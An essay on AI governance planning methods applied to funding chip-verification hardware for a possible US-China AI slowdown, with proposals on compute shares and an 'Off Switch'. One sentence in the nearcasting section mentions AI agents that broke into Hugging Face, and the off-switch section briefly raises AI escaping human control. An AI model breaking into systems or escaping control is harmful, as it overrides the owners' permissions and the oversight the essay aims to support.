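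The auditor needs to check only a small sample. If 1 percent of the records come from forbidden training and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a single verification system could serve many kinds of agreement, such as a ban on training or a list of permitted models. Engineers could therefore start building it before governments have settled the terms of a treaty.

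IFP, an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on any of this, and calls even that figure optimistic. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that he has recommended grants to organisations building the technology.

Governments may not need to wait for new verification equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that they could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo says that the United States and China could start today by sending people to touch the chips and confirm that they are cold and off. But chips earn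 nothing while they are off, so the main benefit of new equipment is that it would make a slowdown cheaper by letting the two countries keep running most of the AI their economies use.

The table lists six methods a funder could use to decide whether to buy it.

| Method | What the planner starts with | What the planner ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Backcasting | A desired end state and a date | A chain of dated steps leading back to the present |
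| Vector field | Widely shared values and present policy | Directions in which policy should move |
| Nearcasting | Today's world and an early date for the key events | A plan for existing people and tools |
| Scenario scrutiny | One proposed policy | A list of ways it could fail, and a better version |
| Way stations | Things any good future would need | An intermediate state to aim for |
| Building options | An action that may become necessary | The ability to take it later |

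### Backcasting

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named this method in a 1982 article on energy policy. Planners at the time mostly projected energy demand and then asked how to meet it. Robinson preferred to choose a desirable future and work out how to reach it.

Robinson set out the steps more fully in 1990. The planner decides what the study is for and how many years it covers, turns broad goals into specific targets, describes the present system, and lists the outside forces the planner can't control. The planner then builds a scenario that connects the present to the targets, and examines its social, economic and environmental effects. If the effects are unacceptable, or no scenario connects the present to the targets, the planner changes the targets and tries again.

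In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down in 2029, which gives an end state to plan the hardware around. This example assumes the hardware has to be ready that January. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months, and Alexander's estimate was one to two years. The example adds six months beforehand to set up a place to test the hardware and a year afterwards for experts to try to defeat it, but both figures are invented. Counting back from January 2029, work has to start between the middle of 2025 and January 2027. A funder who wants to be ready for that deal is therefore almost out of time or already late.

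Working backwards from a deal in 2029 is useful because someone looking forward from 2026 may feel that the deal is too far away to require anything yet. But if no deal comes, the calculation gives no reason to have built the equipment. Working backwards also identifies what has to happen without showing that anyone will do it.

### The vector field approach

In 2018, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn proposed a method for AI policy that doesn't need an end state. They modelled it on a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point in a space, much as a weather map shows the wind direction in each town. Governments start from different places and want different things, so no single programme would suit them all, but the prospect of superintelligence may still give them reasons to move in the same direction.

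The planner first lists what is unusual about the technology, then asks how each feature changes the importance of things people already value. For example, if AI could make the world vastly richer, it becomes easier to make sure that everybody gets a share. Bostrom and colleagues recommend, among other things, moving towards a world that could stabilise itself, with extensive monitoring if necessary, in case nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.

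Paying for verification hardware is a move in that direction from almost any starting point. But a government that can see into every data centre can also spy on the people who use AI, which most of us want less of. The funder can look for designs that avoid this conflict. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* suggests chips that prove which country they are in without revealing their exact location. Kokotajlo describes a device, not yet invented, that would carry the auditors' own AI into a rival's data centre. The AI would inspect everything and report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and then the auditors would destroy the device.

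A planner can use a distant good arrangement to choose a direction, but not to work out how far to go or what lies in between. A step in the right direction can also make things worse, which is known as the problem of second best. Comparing a proposal with the distant arrangement is better for judging whether it is roughly sensible than for deciding how much money it should get.

### Nearcasting

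In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), Karnofsky asks what people should do if the key events in AI development happen soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. The planner assumes an early date and today's companies, laws and techniques, then works out what each main actor should do. Karnofsky's own nearcasts feature an imaginary AI company, Magma, and a monitoring body that could be anything from a small nonprofit to an international agency. The method produces a plan that existing people could follow and a list of what they would want but lack.

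If a frightening accident led Washington and Beijing to negotiate next spring, the new equipment wouldn't be ready. IFP expects intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) warns that each country might have to switch off the large majority of its chips for a while. So a funder who nearcasts would begin with what could help within months, such as lists of data centres, trained inspectors, agreed rules for their access, and simple devices that technicians can add to existing buildings. New chips with built-in verification would come last, because companies would need years to design them and replace the old ones.

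Some people would call a nearcast an ordinary forecast because they expect the key events soon. Kokotajlo's median estimate, for example, is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. For people who expect the key events much later, the weakness is that today's facts will be out of date by then. A nearcast from 2022 would have missed both the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the White House accord. The method also neglects anything that takes a long time to build, even if it would be the most useful.

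### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a concrete story in which it makes the world better. The writer assumes that the policy passes, then repeatedly asks what happens next. At each point, the writer asks whether anyone could do better by acting differently, and what would happen if a favourable assumption were false. If the story breaks down, the writer changes the policy and tries again.

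Some proposals have almost no content. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may have no idea what this would involve. Others leave out what should happen if they succeed. For example, a plan for the United States to beat China to human-level AI by a year may not cover what to do with that year. A proposal may also miss the main problem. In the race that *AI 2027* describes, a company must either continue with an AI it doesn't trust or let a Chinese rival two months behind take the lead. A law making developers liable for damage wouldn't do much about that choice.

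The method has already affected views about verification hardware. While writing *AI 2040*, its authors wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but they noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they say this also changed what they want governments to do now.

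Suppose Congress pays for the devices in 2027, and American engineers finish them in 2028. China would suspect that the devices contain hidden transmitters and refuse to install them. American companies would fear for their secrets and lobby against the devices. A funder should therefore prefer designs that neither side has to take on trust, like those Cankaya and colleagues are trying to produce, and should involve Chinese engineers early. IFP similarly wants the American government to use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures.

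IFP also proposes a contest that would test some of this with real machines. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would be a much harder test than a story, because a writer may not think of the best way to cheat.

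Governments more often use scenarios to explore what might happen to them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures and leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test policies in each. CFG's *AI Preparedness* also starts with five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that improves itself, and looks for policies that suit them all. Scenario scrutiny instead adds one policy to one story to see what it changes. It needs to be supplemented by testing the policy across several futures, because a policy that does well in one story may do badly in most others.

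The AI Futures Project admits that scenario scrutiny can also make the writer overconfident. One reader objected that asking whether leaders are following their incentives is useless when the leader is Donald Trump. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, but thinks a story should explain why they don't. That seems a fair answer for a single bad decision, but no writer can anticipate many such decisions.

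### Way stations

The philosopher William MacAskill doesn't think anyone can describe the ideal society, and expects our descendants to find most of our attempts horrifying. But he also thinks that solving one urgent problem at a time won't be enough during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they can climb to higher ground and look around. (Simmons might reply that the high ground could be a foothill, but at least they could see the mountains from there.)

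The planner first asks what a society would want whatever its final aims. MacAskill's provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for choosing well, such as public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The planner then favours present actions that bring these things closer and rule out few futures.

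Almost any society should want to avoid a dangerous race, and verification hardware would help countries do so. The method also gives a reason to worry about making inspections permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless somebody renews them. Its main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. They started negotiating final terms after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. An inspection agreement could similarly lapse after five years unless both governments renewed it, and engineers could make the taps easy to remove.

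The items on MacAskill's list can conflict. He wants the intermediate state to keep a wide range of futures possible, but also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An inspection agreement that expires every five years, for example, makes permanent surveillance less likely but gives each country a regular opportunity to start racing again. The idea of a way station doesn't settle which danger is worse.

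### Building the option first

MIRI's technical governance team thinks the world should halt frontier AI development, possibly for decades. Since most governments disagree, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks them to take the smaller step of building an "Off Switch". This is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI projects everywhere if governments ever decide to. They could build it without committing to use it.

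A planner using this method picks an action that may become necessary and lists everything it would require. The planner then builds the parts that take longest, and decides who may use them and under what conditions. Even a government that doubts AI will ever escape human control might want to be able to shut down a terrorist project.

The United States did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1959 its defence research agency began Project Vela to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Four years later, a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere and in space, but not underground. IFP cites Vela as a precedent for a government programme on AI verification.

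Paying for an option is usually much cheaper than paying for the whole arrangement. Suppose having the equipment ready would save $100 billion in lost business if the United States and China agreed to slow down, and the chance of this is 10 percent. The expected saving is $10 billion, so a government that bought all the equipment now for $10 billion would only break even. If it instead spent $100 million on prototypes and bought the rest only if an agreement came, its expected cost would be $0.1 billion + 10% × $9.9 billion, or about $1.1 billion. The expected saving would still be $10 billion, provided that factories could deliver in time. (The saving, the chance and the price of the prototypes are invented.)

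An option can also do harm. Whoever controls an off switch may use it against rivals, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium even under its preferred plan. Developers may take more risks if they believe somebody can always stop them. A government that waits for better evidence before deciding may wait too long. The same paper also acknowledges that nobody has worked out a detailed design for the switch, so it isn't yet clear which parts would take longest to build.

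### Do these methods improve decisions?

Jaco Quist and colleagues (2011) followed up three Dutch backcasting projects on food and land use about ten years later. Two had led to much further research and other activity, and the third to very little. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement if they were overconfident before.

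Neither study shows that anyone made a better decision. A project can inspire ten years of work in the wrong direction, and a person can be properly uncertain and still choose badly. The AI Futures Project's experience is also mixed. Writing *AI 2040* led the project to give verification technology a higher priority, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about putting the deal with China before American regulation, which is a large issue for scenario scrutiny to have missed.

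A better test would give the same proposals to two groups of officials, ask one group to use a method and the other to discuss the proposals as usual, and later compare how well each group predicted the results. Until then, it makes sense to use several methods, because they go wrong in different ways. For the hardware, all six methods favor paying for prototypes and for attempts to defeat them. They differ on when to start work on new chips. A planner who counts back from a distant date would start immediately because new chips take so long, while a nearcaster would leave them until last. The funder should choose between these based on how soon it expects the key events.

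### Eighty percent for customers

Funding prototypes is only one thing the American government could do without waiting for China. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gives a list of others that would make a later agreement easier:

- Require AI companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development.
- Either enforce the export controls on chips or repeal them.
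- Have intelligence agencies track AI chips and look for secret projects.
- Protect whistleblowers, and require companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave.
- Hire experts who can test models and judge whether a company's safety arguments are any good.

The AI Futures Project's list in *AI 2040* also includes limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer the public, an idea that even 1a3orn likes.

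The rule about computing power is the most ambitious item, but Kokotajlo thinks it is more feasible than people in Washington expect. If a company now uses 60 percent of its chips for research (an invented figure), the rule would cut that share to a third of its present level while letting the company earn more from customers. The August proposals go further and would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

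A company could cheat by having a customer use its models to produce training data, then buying the data back. The proposals would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Companies might also label ordinary research as safety research, but they would have little reason to if they had to publish it, because competitors would benefit from work they had paid for. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

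The main weakness is that a fixed share slows companies most while their models are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. An alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. This rule would matter most if AI began to improve very quickly. People who doubt that this will happen can accept the rule more easily, because it would change little if they are right.

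These rules would also help a funder test the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists how computing power is divided between training and running models as something outsiders could check. Under an 80 percent rule, auditors inside American companies would already know the true division. Engineers could install prototype taps in the same buildings and compare the readings with the auditors' figures to see how often the taps were wrong. That would be far harder to find out in a Chinese data centre.

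### Four questions before paying

The methods take time, and officials often have very little. For a quicker check, they can answer four questions about any proposal that starts from a distant arrangement.

1. Who would act? "The world should build verification hardware" names nobody. A philanthropic funder could pay for a test cluster alone, but only governments or large companies could equip every data centre.

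2. What is their first step? It should be something they can do by a particular date without anybody else's consent. For this funder, it might be to buy the cluster and announce a contest by the summer of 2027.

3. Does the step help if the rest never comes? For the hardware, the answer is only partly yes. A national regulator could use it but may not need it, because IFP and the AI Futures Project both think that governments could enforce domestic rules without new technology. It has other uses, though. IFP suggests that companies could prove to one another that they aren't training models on dangerous virology research. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that similar mechanisms could block some kinds of misuse. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports on security chips, already common in Chromebooks and data centres,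 that let owners control what software runs on their machines. A funder who thinks a treaty very unlikely should favour prototypes with uses like these.

4. What would change the plan? It is best to decide this before spending the money, since people find reasons to continue with projects they have started. Kokotajlo would move towards a full shutdown if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades, and towards something faster if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China. For the hardware, if contest teams kept cheating without getting caught, the funder should move the money to human inspectors. If developers learned to train frontier models on chips scattered across thousands of small sites, taps in large data centres would no longer be worth buying. If Washington and Beijing opened serious talks, governments should start ordering equipment in bulk.
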